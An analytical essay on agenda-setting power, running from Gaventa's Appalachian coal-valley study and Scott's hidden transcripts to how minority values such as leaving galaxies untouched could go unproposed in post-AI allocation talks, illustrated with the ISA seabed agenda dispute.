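For five years a community development council asked the American Association for land for housing and new industry. The company refused, and would not even consider giving up half an acre for a health clinic. Its general manager said that the people and the company would both be better off "if they would be off our lands". Because the landowner was a private company, no public body had to vote on these requests.

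Residents also had trouble finding a place to meet. Nader, the consumer campaigner, reported in an undated newspaper column, *Coal Country, Scarred Area*, that many churches stood on coal land and took contributions from coal companies. Most would not let residents meet in their buildings. One church that was more willing burned down in 1975, and a nursery and a health clinic later burned down at night. People in the valley talked of arson, but the police never caught anyone.

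Protest still grew, and by 1973 residents had begun to challenge the company openly and the council had obtained some land. Save Our Cumberland Mountains, a group of about 200 people, was contesting strip mining and the coal owners' low taxes across five counties. Granada, a British television company, made a film about the valley, and after bad publicity in England the American Association sold its holdings to J. M. Huber, an American firm. Huber indicated that it might sell local families an acre or two. Nader thought Huber was trying to separate the families from the campaign against strip mining.

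Residents also tried to get land of their own. In a lecture for the Schumacher Center for a New Economics, a local organiser recalled that in 1977 they found forty acres for sale, about a thousandth of what the American Association had owned, but had no money. A regional trust bought the land for $20,000 and then negotiated with the residents' new community land trust.

These protests test the theory, because contented people would have had little use for a campaign. But Gaventa's involvement complicates the test. He worked on the early studies of coal taxes and wrote a report on them for Save Our Cumberland Mountains, so he helped to weaken the barriers whose effects he was studying. Ted Benton's worry about Lukes applies here, since a helpful outsider also has influence and may teach people a grievance they did not have. The residents' request to Gaventa in 1971 is a good answer to this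 worry, because they already thought things were bad and wanted the owner to know it.

### How defeat teaches silence

Gaventa's main claim is that the dimensions of power reinforce each other. A company that wins open fights gains money and influence, which it can use to build barriers around the places where people make decisions. It can also pay for newspapers and ceremonies that make its position look natural. People who keep losing come to expect defeat and stop trying. The company then no longer has to spend anything on fighting them, and outsiders take their silence for consent, as the 1905 history did when it described the tenants as the company's friends.

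A small example shows why such silence can last. Suppose a tenant gains 100 from a successful complaint and loses 20 from a failed one. Complaining makes sense if the tenant thinks the chance of success is above one in six, or about 17%. A tenant who puts the chance at 30% will complain. After several neighbours have complained and lost, tenants lower their estimate to 10% and stop complaining. If the company later weakens, so that half of all complaints would succeed, nobody finds out because nobody is complaining.

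Under this part of the theory, the tenants may stay silent even if they are quite sure that the company is treating them unjustly. Their only mistake is about their chances of success, which they judged correctly when they first fell silent.

Gaventa expected that a weaker barrier would help but would not produce a rebellion by itself. People who have been quiet for a long time first have to believe their situation could change, then agree on an issue, and then organise before they can win or lose an open decision. Outsiders may join either side at any of these stages. He also thought that people who had spoken up about one grievance might go on to raise others, against other opponents.

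Events in the valley fit this fairly well. Save Our Cumberland Mountains started with taxes and strip mining and took up many other issues over the next forty years. If the fires at the nursery and clinic were arson, they suggest that when one barrier weakens, somebody may put up another. But the theory leaves open how much a barrier has to weaken and how long the effect should take. A long delay would seem to fit it as well as a short one, which makes this the hardest part to test.

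### Out of the powerful's sight

James Scott, a political scientist who also kept sheep, noticed something similar with his electric fence. Dissident Voice's *In the Crevices Between Submission and Revolution*, a detailed account of his *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), quotes the passage. After a few shocks, the sheep avoided the fence, and they stayed away for days when Scott forgot to switch the power back on. He thought people were different. Tenants and sharecroppers, he wrote, keep testing the fence by poaching and pilfering, and they can share their anger and plan revenge.

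Scott thought theorists of power had mistaken a show of acceptance for real acceptance. He distinguished two versions of false consciousness. In the thick version, the powerful persuade people to believe in the values that justify their low position, so they consent to it. In the thin version, people dislike their position but resign themselves to it because they think it is natural and inevitable. He found little evidence for the thick version, and he objected that neither version could explain how change starts from below.

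Dissident Voice places Gaventa's account of anticipated reactions close to the thin version, but the two differ because a tenant who stays silent for fear of eviction may not believe that the landlord's power is natural or permanent. Scott's criticism therefore leaves the second dimension of power largely unaffected. It is aimed at the third, where Gaventa suggested that people in the valley had absorbed the company's view of the world.

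According to Scott, subordinate people have a public transcript, which is how they speak and act in front of the powerful, and a hidden transcript, which is what they say among themselves. In an essay on everyday resistance, he argued that foot-dragging and false compliance are forms of politics, and often the most important forms that poor people have. He also thought that parades and ceremonies do more to reassure the powerful than to convince anyone below them. The mass meeting in Middlesborough may have worked the same way. The remark about the stolen mountain seems closer to the hidden transcript, since a resident might make it on the porch to a sympathetic student but not to the company's manager.

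Scott acknowledged some of his theory's limits. He allowed that people might come to accept their position if many of them could expect to hold power later, if good service would earn them their freedom, or if someone watched them closely and kept them too isolated to talk to one another. Churches that would not host a meeting left people in the valley somewhat more isolated, though still able to talk at home. Scott drew most of his evidence from slaves, serfs and Indian untouchables, and thought his analysis less relevant to domination through markets and bureaucratic rules. In the valley, one landlord could evict people at will, but the price of coal and the rules of a pension fund also mattered. *Analyzing peasant consciousness* (2009) observes that *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* is less empirical than Scott's earlier work on peasants.

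Scott's argument may also become as hard to refute as the one he attacked. If protest shows resistance and silence shows hidden resistance, then no behaviour would show that people accept their position. A man who takes coal from a company's land may be defying the company, or he may just need fuel. To tell which, we need the same kind of evidence as before, such as what he said to people he trusted.

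### The valley fifty years later

Gaventa largely accepted the criticism. In his 2018 remarks he called it one of the most useful the book had received, and agreed that by concentrating on quiescence he might have overlooked resistance that was hidden from researchers like him. But he still wanted to ask why people stay quiet. He argued that researchers who ask only that question may miss the resistance that exists, but that if they ask only why people resist, they may celebrate small local efforts without asking whether these change anything larger.

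By then the valley had turned from Democratic to Republican. When he first worked there, many walls had pictures of Franklin Roosevelt and John Kennedy. In 2016 Donald Trump received about 80 per cent of the vote in the four counties that the valley crosses, though Barack Obama had already lost there by wide margins in 2008 and 2012. The counties were still poor, with between 22 and 38 per cent of their residents living in poverty, compared with 15.5 per cent nationally.

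Gaventa argued that studies of presidential elections miss the political organising in the region. Two groups that began in small communities controlled by mining interests had grown into statewide organisations, one in Tennessee and one in Kentucky, with black and white members. Others had set up land trusts or used direct action against mountaintop-removal mining. Turnout in the central mining region was also among the lowest in the country, he added in 2019, so the votes cast could not show that people who didn't vote agreed.

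People who stayed at home neither endorsed Trump nor joined a campaign against strip mining. The organisations show that resistance was possible and that it lasted, though we cannot tell from a list of groups what share of the valley supported them. Gaventa pointed out that Trump promised mining jobs and paid attention to the region when other candidates hardly visited it. Voters who responded to that were taking part openly and for an understandable reason, even if the promised jobs did not appear, so their votes should not be treated as a new form of quiescence.

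The ownership of the land has changed less than the politics. The land appears to have passed from British to American and then to Chinese owners, although Gaventa found the real ownership hard to trace. In 2019 The Nature Conservancy, a large environmental organisation, bought nearly all the valley's forested land, and the last mines closed in 2020. For *Power and Just Transitions*, Gaventa and Schwartzman (2026) went back to study the valley after coal and found that new forms of power had appeared while old ones remained. The original theory tied the valley's silence to a coal company. If large outside owners still limit what residents can do now that the coal has gone, control of the land may have mattered more than what the company taught people to believe.

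### How much can one valley prove?

*Power and Powerlessness* meets more of the four requirements in the earlier test than most studies of nondecisions. Residents expressed their grievances in their own words. The barriers they faced included evictions, the refusal of land and the lack of places to meet. Gaventa could also compare the valley's quiet periods with its rebellious ones. The strikes of 1931 and 1932 are strong evidence that residents were not indifferent, because the strikers risked their homes and sometimes their lives.

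*Extending Gaventa*, a conference paper that reads the study through Foucault, argues that Gaventa concentrates on the third dimension of power. His account of that dimension is the most ambitious part of the book, but the evidence for the second dimension is better. Fear, dependence and a realistic expectation of defeat explain most of the silence. The shaping of beliefs probably played some part in the attack on the Communist union and in the loyalty to Boyle, but in both cases people also had reasons that did not come from those in power.

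The valley was also an extreme case. One company owned 85 per cent of the land, so it held almost every means of stopping a demand. This makes the means easier to see, and the case shows that defeat, silence and apparent consent can reinforce each other for decades. It can't show how often that happens where power is less concentrated. Ownership elsewhere in the coalfields was concentrated too, though less so. In eleven coal counties of eastern Kentucky, 31 people and corporations controlled 80 per cent of the coal wealth. To support a general theory, researchers would need to show that people were quieter where fewer owners held more of the land, and that other differences between the counties did not explain this.

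The theory also depends on repetition, since people learn from one defeat not to risk another. Delegations would have little time to learn this if allocation talks met only once, but delegates would bring memories of other negotiations. A small delegation that had lost every dispute over trade or climate might not put forward its proposal for untouched star systems. Its members could still believe in it and complain about the talks among themselves, as Scott would expect, but the proposal would not be on the agenda.

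## How might the long-term future be divided after advanced AI, and who would set the agenda?

A few writers have suggested how people might divide the long-term future or decide what to do with it, though nobody has convened talks on dividing it. Their proposals are recent and mostly tentative. The writers tend to say more about what a good procedure would achieve than about who would set its agenda, so we often have to infer who would set the agenda from the procedure's goals.

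### A convention with one host

The philosopher William MacAskill (2026) describes something close to the talks imagined so far. His rough note *Idea*, which he did not plan to take further, starts from the possibility of an intelligence explosion. AI would speed up technological development, including the development of AI itself, about as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Humanity might then have only months or a few years to settle questions such as who may take the resources of space.

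A panel of leading experts would trigger the convention when they decided that the world had crossed a threshold marking the start of the explosion. Measures of AI ability, AI investment and the wider economy would guide their decision. MacAskill wants the trigger to come before AI could seriously threaten human control and before one country becomes far more powerful than the rest, but late enough that politicians can see what is coming and AI can help them deliberate.

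The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month when the panel gave the signal, and would hold the convention during that month. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did nothing aggressive, such as stealing model weights, the files that make up a trained AI system. MacAskill names some European countries and China as the most important guests. They would give input, but he expects the United States would probably still be "calling the shots". He compares this to the founding of the United Nations, when, by his account, the United States wrote almost the whole charter.

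The delegates would draft treaties on matters that have little or no regulation now:

- limits on further AI development
- investment in AI safety
- who may have superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans in every domain
- newly valuable resources on Earth, such as deuterium in the oceans for fusion power
- newly valuable resources in space, such as solar power
- new weapons of mass destruction and other disruptive technologies, such as advanced surveillance
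- the protection of democracy once machines can replace workers, soldiers and police
- people's economic power once their labour is obsolete
- the rights of digital beings, and which kinds of AI people may create
- issues that nobody has thought of yet

A month is very short for all this, but MacAskill replies that the delegates could extend it or use it to delay irreversible steps such as grabbing space resources. He also expects people to prepare beforehand, noting that most of the work of drafting a new country's constitution often happens well before the constitutional convention meets.

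On MacAskill's account, the host would have the most control over the agenda. The preparation suggests that think-tanks would also have a lot of influence, because delegates in a hurry would work from drafts the think-tanks had already written. Supporters of a value system with no think-tank would have no draft to put forward. They might also have no delegate, because the delegations would represent countries. If they made up 2% of the world's population, or about 160 million people, but were spread evenly, they would be a small minority in every country and might have no government to speak for them.

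The view that humanity should leave most star systems untouched could come up under the last item or under space resources, although that heading already implies that stars are something to use. In *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay for Forethought, the research organisation where he works, MacAskill asks how many star systems, if any, should be nature reserves, and what to do about people who don't value owning distant stars at all. He says he has no good answers. Someone would still have to raise these questions at the convention.

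MacAskill anticipates the objection that the United States could gain more by racing ahead, and answers that a pause would make other countries less likely to steal American AI models or attack first. This gives the host a reason to invite China, which could do either, but no similar reason to invite a small religious community.

There might also be no convention. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what happens if the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) gets so far ahead that it becomes a de facto world government. By default, the project's governing board would decide what the AI obeyed, and so would control the agenda for everyone. The paper argues that this possibility strengthens the case for several democracies running the project together. They would have an interim agreement and fixed, weighted votes, so no country could gain power by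 creating millions of digital citizens.

Part of the case for admitting only democracies is that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number represented by a hundred million, whereas moving from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it by only ten or so. This is a good argument against dictatorship, but representing many people doesn't guarantee representing many outlooks, because outlooks are not spread evenly across countries. Most Ibadi Muslims, for example, live in Oman and a few parts of Africa, so a coalition could represent half a billion people but hardly any Ibadis. *AGI and World Government* also notes that most beings who matter morally are animals, digital minds or not yet born. They would be unrepresented whether the coalition included only democracies or all of humanity, and would depend on some voter caring about them.

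### Putting off the choice

MacAskill has also suggested that people should not choose a final destination yet. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, he proposes aiming for "viatopia", a halfway stage from which society has a good chance of getting close to the best possible future, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. Similarly, a teenager who doesn't know what career to choose can still see that a good education will help. More precisely, a viatopia is a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome.

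MacAskill contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which picks an ideal society and has a bad record, and with fixing urgent problems one at a time, which gives little help when many huge problems arrive together. The long reflection, which he and the philosopher Toby Ord promoted earlier, is one version of viatopia. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe and then debate what the most flourishing society would be. MacAskill now thinks this might not take long with superintelligent help.

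MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes material abundance, technological capability and the ability to avoid war, which he thinks would help a society whatever its aims. It also includes keeping many futures possible and arranging debate so that better arguments win over time.

He does not say who would run such a society. Presumably a great deal of power would go to whoever decided when people had reflected enough and which actions to forbid until then because they would close off options. Some value systems also fit the list badly. The Amish, who restrict technology on purpose, might deny that more technological capability helps them achieve their aims. A believer who thinks God has already settled the question may see no point in reopening it. Both could take part, but they would begin by disputing the terms of the debate, and they would need someone's permission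 to do that.

In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib object that these ideas might turn out illiberal in practice. They point out that an economy growing at 3 per cent a year becomes more than 350 times larger in 200 years, so a reflection of that length could come before radical change only if somebody stopped growth, perhaps by banning space settlement and AI development. If nobody stops growth, they say, it is unclear what the proposal adds, because liberal societies have already been reflecting for centuries.

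The objection is strong against a period of reflection that lasts for centuries but much weaker against one that lasts a few years, which is closer to what MacAskill now has in mind. It also shows that waiting favors some values over others. A ban on interstellar settlement gives people who want the stars left alone everything they want while it lasts. Without a ban, settlers could take that choice away from them.

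### Counting everyone's values

Deep democracy would bring every person's values into the decision. In *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (2025), John, a philosopher, defines it as aligning AGI to a process that is "arbitrarily sensitive to every person's entire value function", meaning everything the person cares about and how much. He offers it to people who cannot align AGI to their own values, think it would be wrong to, or fear a destructive race if everyone tried. He argues that it would prevent a tyranny of the majority, so that even very unusual values would have some place in the future.

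Fin Moorhouse, a researcher at Forethought commenting as finm, replied that deep democracy was underspecified. He wrote that a system that responds deeply to everyone's values is "close to being good by definition", but that any actual system has to make trade-offs and somebody must decide who gets to take part. He became more sympathetic after John said he liked Nash bargaining, a method from game theory. But he pointed out that Nash bargaining generally gives a different result from the utilitarian ideal to which John had compared deep democracy.

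In Nash bargaining, each side rates every option, and the method selects the option with the highest product of gains over what each side would get without a deal. For two sides with ratings u₁ and u₂, and no-deal values d₁ and d₂, it maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

It considers only options that leave neither side worse off than no deal would. Suppose settlers want to use the stars, preservers want to leave them alone, and both would get zero if the talks failed.

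| Option | Settlers | Preservers | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle everything | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Settle everything except a few small reserves | 9 | 2 | 18 |
| Settle half and leave half untouched | 8 | 6 | 48 |

The method selects the equal division. But if nobody puts that option on the list, it selects the small reserves, and the preservers get 2 instead of 6, even though everybody is represented and the method counts every rating correctly.

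The no-deal values matter just as much. Suppose settlers would take most of the stars if the talks failed, an outcome they rate at 8.5. They would then reject the equal division because it would leave them worse off than no deal, and the small reserves would win with a product of 0.5 × 2 = 1.

John could answer that a process with access to people's entire value functions would find the missing option by itself. An ideal process would, but a real one could ask people only a limited number of questions, so in practice whoever wrote the questions, listed the options and set the no-deal values would control the agenda. AI might search for missing options, but it might also filter them out. Small groups of living people would do better under this process than under the convention. Animals, digital minds and future people would still need someone to speak for them, unless the designers had included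 them as parties.

### Why a small minority could have so much to lose

*Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) argues that a value system with few supporters might get far more than a small share of the future through moral trade, an exchange that leaves each party better off by its own moral view. Keeping such a value system off the agenda could therefore deprive it of the gains from trade as well as its small share. In the paper's example of moral trade, Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, so Bob starts recycling and Annie stops littering.

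In their larger example, most people might want a good life of a familiar kind, for which the Milky Way is plenty, while a smaller group wants to create as much wellbeing as possible. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took every other reachable galaxy, both could get nearly everything they wanted.

Suppose there are a thousand reachable galaxies and the minority is 1 per cent of the population. Equal shares per person would give the minority ten, and trade could give it 999. If nobody raises the question of distant galaxies, the minority could get none of those 999, even though the majority would have traded them away for very little.

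Trade works less well when two groups want the same thing. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect small gains from trade between groups that value each extra galaxy as much as the last and don't mind waiting, because what one gains the other loses. Preservers could therefore easily make a deal with people who care only about the Milky Way, but would struggle to make one with the group that wants to fill the other galaxies with happy beings.

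The Forethought essay names several obstacles to trade. If only a few people hold power, they will probably represent fewer moral views. A majority could also ban something that it doesn't much value but a minority values highly. A ban leaves a record that the minority can quote and contest, but a view that nobody in a small ruling group holds may never come up.

The result also depends on the procedure. People might vote to show loyalty to their social group, and a procedure that satisfies preferences can produce a different result from one that pools people's judgments about what is right. Timing can change the result even under the same procedure. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that many people today would settle for a comfortable life, but that once they were very rich, they might want ever more galaxies and become much harder to satisfy. A minority with large ambitions would therefore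 do better to raise them early, when few others are likely to be thinking about distant galaxies.

Threats are another danger. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can demand resources from him by threatening to mistreat many animals. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that even a few threats, if carried out, could destroy much of the future's value. The risk of being threatened also gives Bob a reason to hide what he cares about, and if he does, nobody can offer him a trade.

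### First come, first served

Goldstein and Salib doubt that the far future needs new institutions. They define liberalism as markets under democratic government, and argue that most of the standard reasons for it will still hold when AI is advanced and people live across many star systems. Markets reveal information that people could not put into words, move resources to those who value them most and reward innovation. Democracies supply public goods, remove bad leaders without bloodshed and help groups with different values compromise. Both would need adapting. For instance, if anyone could manufacture AI voters, whoever bought the most computing power could buy elections.

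Goldstein and Salib disagree with MacAskill most directly about space. He fears a rule of "seizers keepers", under which whichever country or company grabs resources first holds them indefinitely. They reply that first owners rarely stay dominant, because trade moves resources to people with better uses for them and democracies can break up firms that grow too powerful. They think that common ownership weakens the incentive to use resources well, and that dividing space equally among everyone would make bargaining too difficult. In their view, clear property rights over medium-sized portions tend to work best, even if they are assigned on a first-come basis.

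One of their examples is U.S. Steel, which no longer dominates the world's steel markets. But it was powerful for long enough to help delay clean air in Gary until 1962, and residents who had breathed the smoke for decades gained little from the company's later decline. The argument from trade has a more serious gap for star systems, because trading a settled system to a new owner cannot make it untouched again.

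Under a first-come rule, thousands of separate claims would determine how much of space each group got and how much was left alone, without anyone having to raise either question. Goldstein and Salib don't discuss who would then control the agenda, but it could plausibly be whoever defines a valid claim. The American Homestead Act of 1862 required settlers to live on their land and cultivate it. A similar rule for space would prevent anyone from claiming a star system in order to leave it alone. If registering a claim were enough, a conservation trust that had the money and acted quickly could compete.

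Markets sometimes serve such views, as when The Nature Conservancy bought the Clear Fork Valley's forest, which the valley's poorer residents could never have afforded. Under this rule, a value system would have no sponsor if its supporters were poor, arrived late, or thought that nobody should own the stars.

Goldstein and Salib would point out that voters can redistribute wealth and that rights protect minorities. Redistribution would give preservers more to spend. But each preserver would benefit from an untouched galaxy no matter who paid for it, so many might leave others to pay. Democracy is supposed to solve this problem by supplying public goods. Goldstein and Salib argue that it does so because leaders need the support of a large coalition and public goods are the cheapest way to keep it. That gives a leader little reason to provide something that only 2 per cent of voters want.

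Current law does not clearly allow first-come claims. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* (2025), a report for the political left, describes space as a commons protected by the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and accuses rich countries and corporations of trying to privatise it. The summary post *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* suggests promoting a reading of the treaty that would make such grabs plainly illegal. But MacAskill considers "seizers keepers" reasonably likely in practice, and says the United States takes a very permissive view of private extraction. The United States may also be best placed to make claims. In a November 2026 podcast summarised in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX's Starship could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity, and whether it could use that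 lead to lock rivals out of space.

Governments could still take up the question of shares, but MacAskill reports that the relevant parties don't discuss it seriously, presumably because they think rapid expansion into space is extremely unlikely within 10 to 30 years. The issue can go undiscussed without anyone having suppressed it. He expects only a short period, perhaps a few years, between people realising that widespread settlement is coming and the start of that settlement.

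In the same Forethought essay, he suggests adding a clause to new space laws or treaties that would make any claim to resources beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. This might be possible now "without much pushback". Governments would then have to discuss shares before anyone could make a valid claim. But the clause would pass because hardly anyone was paying attention, and a company that wanted a first-come rule could exploit the same inattention.

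## How could a value system go unproposed in such talks?

Governments might overlook a clause in a space treaty because few of them are paying attention, but inattention doesn't explain how people who care intensely about space could fail to make a proposal in talks on its future.

Suppose a group wants most galaxies left untouched forever. Some members think God made the galaxies for their own sake, and others think that using a wild place destroys what makes it valuable. The group has supporters in nearly every country but a majority in none. Governments have opened allocation talks, and the only line about space on the agenda is "shares of resources for use".

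### Seven places to get stuck

The talks admit only governments, so the preservers cannot attend on their own behalf. Nobody wrote that rule with them in mind, but rules about seats can still favour one view of what a resource is for. For example, the International Seabed Authority (ISA), which regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, has a 36-member Council with groups of seats for large consumers of the minerals, investors in mining them and exporters, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). Other seats go to developing countries with special interests or are allocated to balance the regions. A country that wants the seabed left alone can win one of these seats, but no group of seats is set aside for that view.

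Mining companies also have trouble getting into the talks. In July 2026 the Assembly of the International Seabed Authority (ISA), in which every member country has a place, debated whether to let contractors attend as observers. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 27 July 2026* (2026) lists the African Group and a dozen countries as wanting to postpone the question until the next session. We know about this debate because the companies had asked to attend.

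The preservers then need a government to speak for them. In 2023 Palau, which has fewer than 20,000 people, and four other countries asked the Assembly to discuss a general policy on protecting the marine environment. The preservers may outnumber Palauans thousands of times over and still have no comparable way to get their proposal discussed, because every foreign minister has more popular causes to pursue. A minister who turns them away may even agree with them. The refusal happens in a national capital, perhaps in a polite letter, so it never appears in the records of the talks.

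If a sponsor does come forward, its delegate has to fit the demand under "shares of resources for use". The obvious way is to claim a share and leave it idle. With a thousand reachable galaxies and equal shares per person, preservers who make up 2 per cent of humanity could keep 20 galaxies untouched. But they want most of the thousand left alone, whoever holds them, which they cannot express as a claim to their own share. Under the agenda, a chair could correctly rule this larger demand off topic.

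Organisers can also narrow a subject by deciding what belongs at the main event. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how this happened in Paris in February 2025. The opening address dismissed existential risk as science fiction. Participating organisations hurriedly arranged their own presentations on security threats and company safety frameworks outside the summit, in hotels around the city.

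The preservers may also arrive after the large delegations have agreed a draft on how to calculate shares. The other delegates will then argue about the numbers in it, and adding a section on untouched galaxies would mean reopening a deal that took months to reach. Anyone who compares drafts can find what was deleted. L'Orient Today's *Failure of UN talks on nuclear nonproliferation* reports that later drafts at the 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty omitted a mention of Iran's "non-compliance," all references to North Korea, and a direct call for the United States and Russia to start negotiating a successor to the New START treaty. Comparing drafts would not reveal the preservers' demand, because no draft ever contained it.

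A short deadline could also keep a value system from being proposed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a Forethought paper, warns that by default people will have no time for "extended deliberation and slow trial and error". In its hypothetical, the events of the past century happen ten times as fast, so the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a 24-hour limit would have led to a quite different and far riskier course.

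The month-long convention that MacAskill proposed would be short of time. Twenty working days of six hours make 120 hours, or 12 hours for each of the ten headings on his list. If 100 delegations each made a five-minute opening statement under a heading, they would use up more than eight of its 12 hours. A chair could then postpone every new topic for lack of time, without having any opinion about how to divide galaxies.

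Others may act while the preservers wait. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light-years away, so nobody could occupy it for millions of years, but a company could register a claim to it or launch a probe that nobody can call back. The seabed shows how early claims complicate later talks. The ISA issued its first rules for exploration in 2000 and is still negotiating the rules for commercial mining. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that two companies with exploration contracts have brought legal proceedings against the ISA over how it handles possible breaches. In March 2025, The Metals Company USA announced that it would apply to mine under the law of the United States, which has not joined the treaty. A country that now proposes leaving the seabed alone has to deal with companies that have spent money expecting to mine it.

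Finally, the preservers' sponsor wants other things from the talks. It may need help with a disease or a border from the same delegations that want the galaxies. The sponsor might then stay silent because of anticipated reactions, as the school administrators in Springdale did. Handling many subjects in a single convention lets delegates trade concessions on one for concessions on another, but also gives each delegate more to lose by annoying the others.

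The table matches each barrier with a form of nondecision-making. It also compares the traces left if the preservers press on and if they give up beforehand.

| Barrier | How it stops the demand | Trace if they press on | Trace if they give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No standing | An existing rule | A rejected application | The rule on who may attend |
| No sponsor | Ministers expect trouble and few votes | Letters in a ministry's files | None |
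| Framing | Accepted values, built into the wording | A ruling that the demand is off topic | The agenda heading |
| Settled draft | Procedure, sometimes new | A rejected amendment | The draft and its date |
| Deadline | Procedure, or a lack of time that nobody planned | A postponed item | The timetable |
| Staked claims | Force, in Bachrach and Baratz's sense of acting without the other side's compliance | A dispute with whoever holds the claim | A register of claims or launches |
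| Other bargains | A threat, or anticipated reactions | A lost bargain, for reasons that may be hard to prove | At most a private memo |

None of the entries in the last column is a refusal. A timetable or a rule about seats looks the same whether or not it has kept anyone out, whereas a written ban, such as the gag rule that the US House of Representatives once applied to antislavery petitions, at least identifies what it excludes.

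One barrier can also hide the effect of another. If the organisers gave the preservers a seat in the last week, the deadline would still stop them from proposing their value system, and a historian might conclude that the seating rule had never mattered.

### Why refusals can disappear

A small calculation shows what such barriers can do to the record. The numbers are only an illustration. Suppose a group gains 100 if the talks hear its proposal. It pays 5 to prepare and present the proposal, and it loses another 20 in its other bargains if it fails to get a hearing. If p is the group's own estimate of its chance of a hearing, it makes the proposal only if

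100p − 5 − 20(1 − p) > 0

This simplifies to 120p > 25, so p has to be above about 0.21. The calculation resembles the one for the tenants in the Clear Fork Valley, but it also includes what a group loses by speaking. The table shows what ends up in the minutes for ten such groups, assuming that their estimates are correct.

| Situation | p | Value of proposing | Groups that propose | Expected hearings | Expected refusals |
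|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 20 | 0.30 | 11 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Penalty of 20, more hostile talks | 0.15 | −7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No penalty, equally hostile talks | 0.15 | 10 | 10 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Penalty of 20, very open talks | 0.90 | 83 | 10 | 9 | 1 |

At p = 0.30, all ten groups propose, and the minutes contain about seven refusals. If the large delegations become more hostile and p halves to 0.15, nobody proposes, so the minutes contain no refusals. An observer who counted refusals might think the talks had become more tolerant. If the organisers then removed the penalty, the threshold for proposing would fall to 0.05. All ten groups would propose, and refusals would rise to eight or nine, although the groups would be no worse off than before.

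A falling count of refusals can therefore mean that exclusion is getting stronger or weaker. In the last row it is weaker, and nearly everyone gets a hearing. The number of hearings distinguishes the two cases, since it is nine in the last row and zero when exclusion is strong. But it can't distinguish hostile talks from talks in which nobody wanted to propose anything.

The drop from seven refusals to none is sudden because all ten groups are identical. If their estimates instead ran from 0.05 to 0.50 in steps of 0.05, six groups would propose, with about 3.8 refusals and 2.3 hearings. If everyone's chances then fell by 0.10, or to zero for those below 0.10, four groups would still propose, with 2.7 refusals and 1.3 hearings. Real talks would probably look more like this, with refusals becoming fewer but not disappearing, which would be harder to notice.

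Consensus rules, under which any member can block a proposal, can make p very small. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva has 65 members, so a member's proposal succeeds only if none of the other 64 objects. If each independently has a 2 per cent chance of objecting, the chance that nobody does is 0.98⁶⁴, or about 0.27, and the group in the example would make its proposal. At 3 per cent each, the chance falls to 0.97⁶⁴, or about 0.14, and the group would not make it.

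The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, an obvious place to raise the future of the galaxies, also works by consensus and has more than 100 members. If each of 100 other members independently had a 2 per cent chance of objecting, p would be only 0.13. Delegations tend to follow their allies, so their objections cluster and p is higher than these figures suggest. A proposer can improve its estimate of p by asking other delegations beforehand, but any refusal then happens in private.

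### The seabed item

The nearest real counterpart to the preservers' demand came before the ISA's Assembly in July 2023. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2023) reported on the last day of the dispute. Chile, Costa Rica, France, Palau and Vanuatu wanted to add an agenda item on a general policy for conserving the marine environment, and Germany wanted to add a periodic review of how the international seabed regime was working. The Assembly adopted its agenda by consensus, so it had no agenda until everyone agreed.

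Mongabay's *Deep-sea mining meetings conclude after stalemate on key agenda items* (2023) reports that the argument took up hours of a five-day meeting and held up other business. The ISA was already under pressure because a two-year period for finishing the mining rules had just expired. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin lists Council decisions on what should happen next. On the last day the Assembly's president, Fanday Turay of Sierra Leone, warned that without consensus the Assembly could not adopt any of the session's work.

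In the reported exchanges that day, opponents mostly avoided arguing against marine protection itself. Nigeria, speaking for the African Group, offered to discuss it under the Secretary-General's annual report or under "other matters". Several countries said that the rules let the Assembly adopt the provisional agenda first and deal with the extra items separately, and the ISA's legal counsel agreed. Brazil and Chile thought the rules were open to interpretation. China said that if the meeting failed to adopt the provisional agenda, "everyone will know who is responsible for this." France answered that its side had already made concessions.

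The sponsors of the environmental item gave way that afternoon. Germany's review got a place on the 2024 agenda, but they got only the right to submit their item again. Chile complained that the Assembly had sidelined the proposal.

Several of the barriers are recognisable here. The provisional agenda served as a settled draft, the deadline meant that every hour of argument used up scarce time, and the sponsors risked being blamed for the loss of everyone else's work. That risk closely resembles the penalty in the model, except that the sponsors took on the burden of proposing and then withdrew to avoid the larger loss.

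The exclusion was disputed in public, however. Environmental groups accused China of obstructing the discussion. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs replied in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on Environmental Protection Organizations* (2023) that a moratorium was not on the agenda because it was "inconsistent with the Rules of Procedure". This goes further than the reported advice of the legal counsel, who had said that the Assembly could adopt the two lists separately. Her advice allowed the Assembly to leave the item aside but did not make the item improper.

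Chinese experts quoted by the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, objected that South Korea, Norway and many other countries had also opposed the talks. They may well be right. When one objection is enough to keep an item off the agenda, other opponents can stay quiet and let someone else take the blame. Counting only those who spoke against an item may therefore understate the opposition, just as counting only those who proposed it may understate the support.

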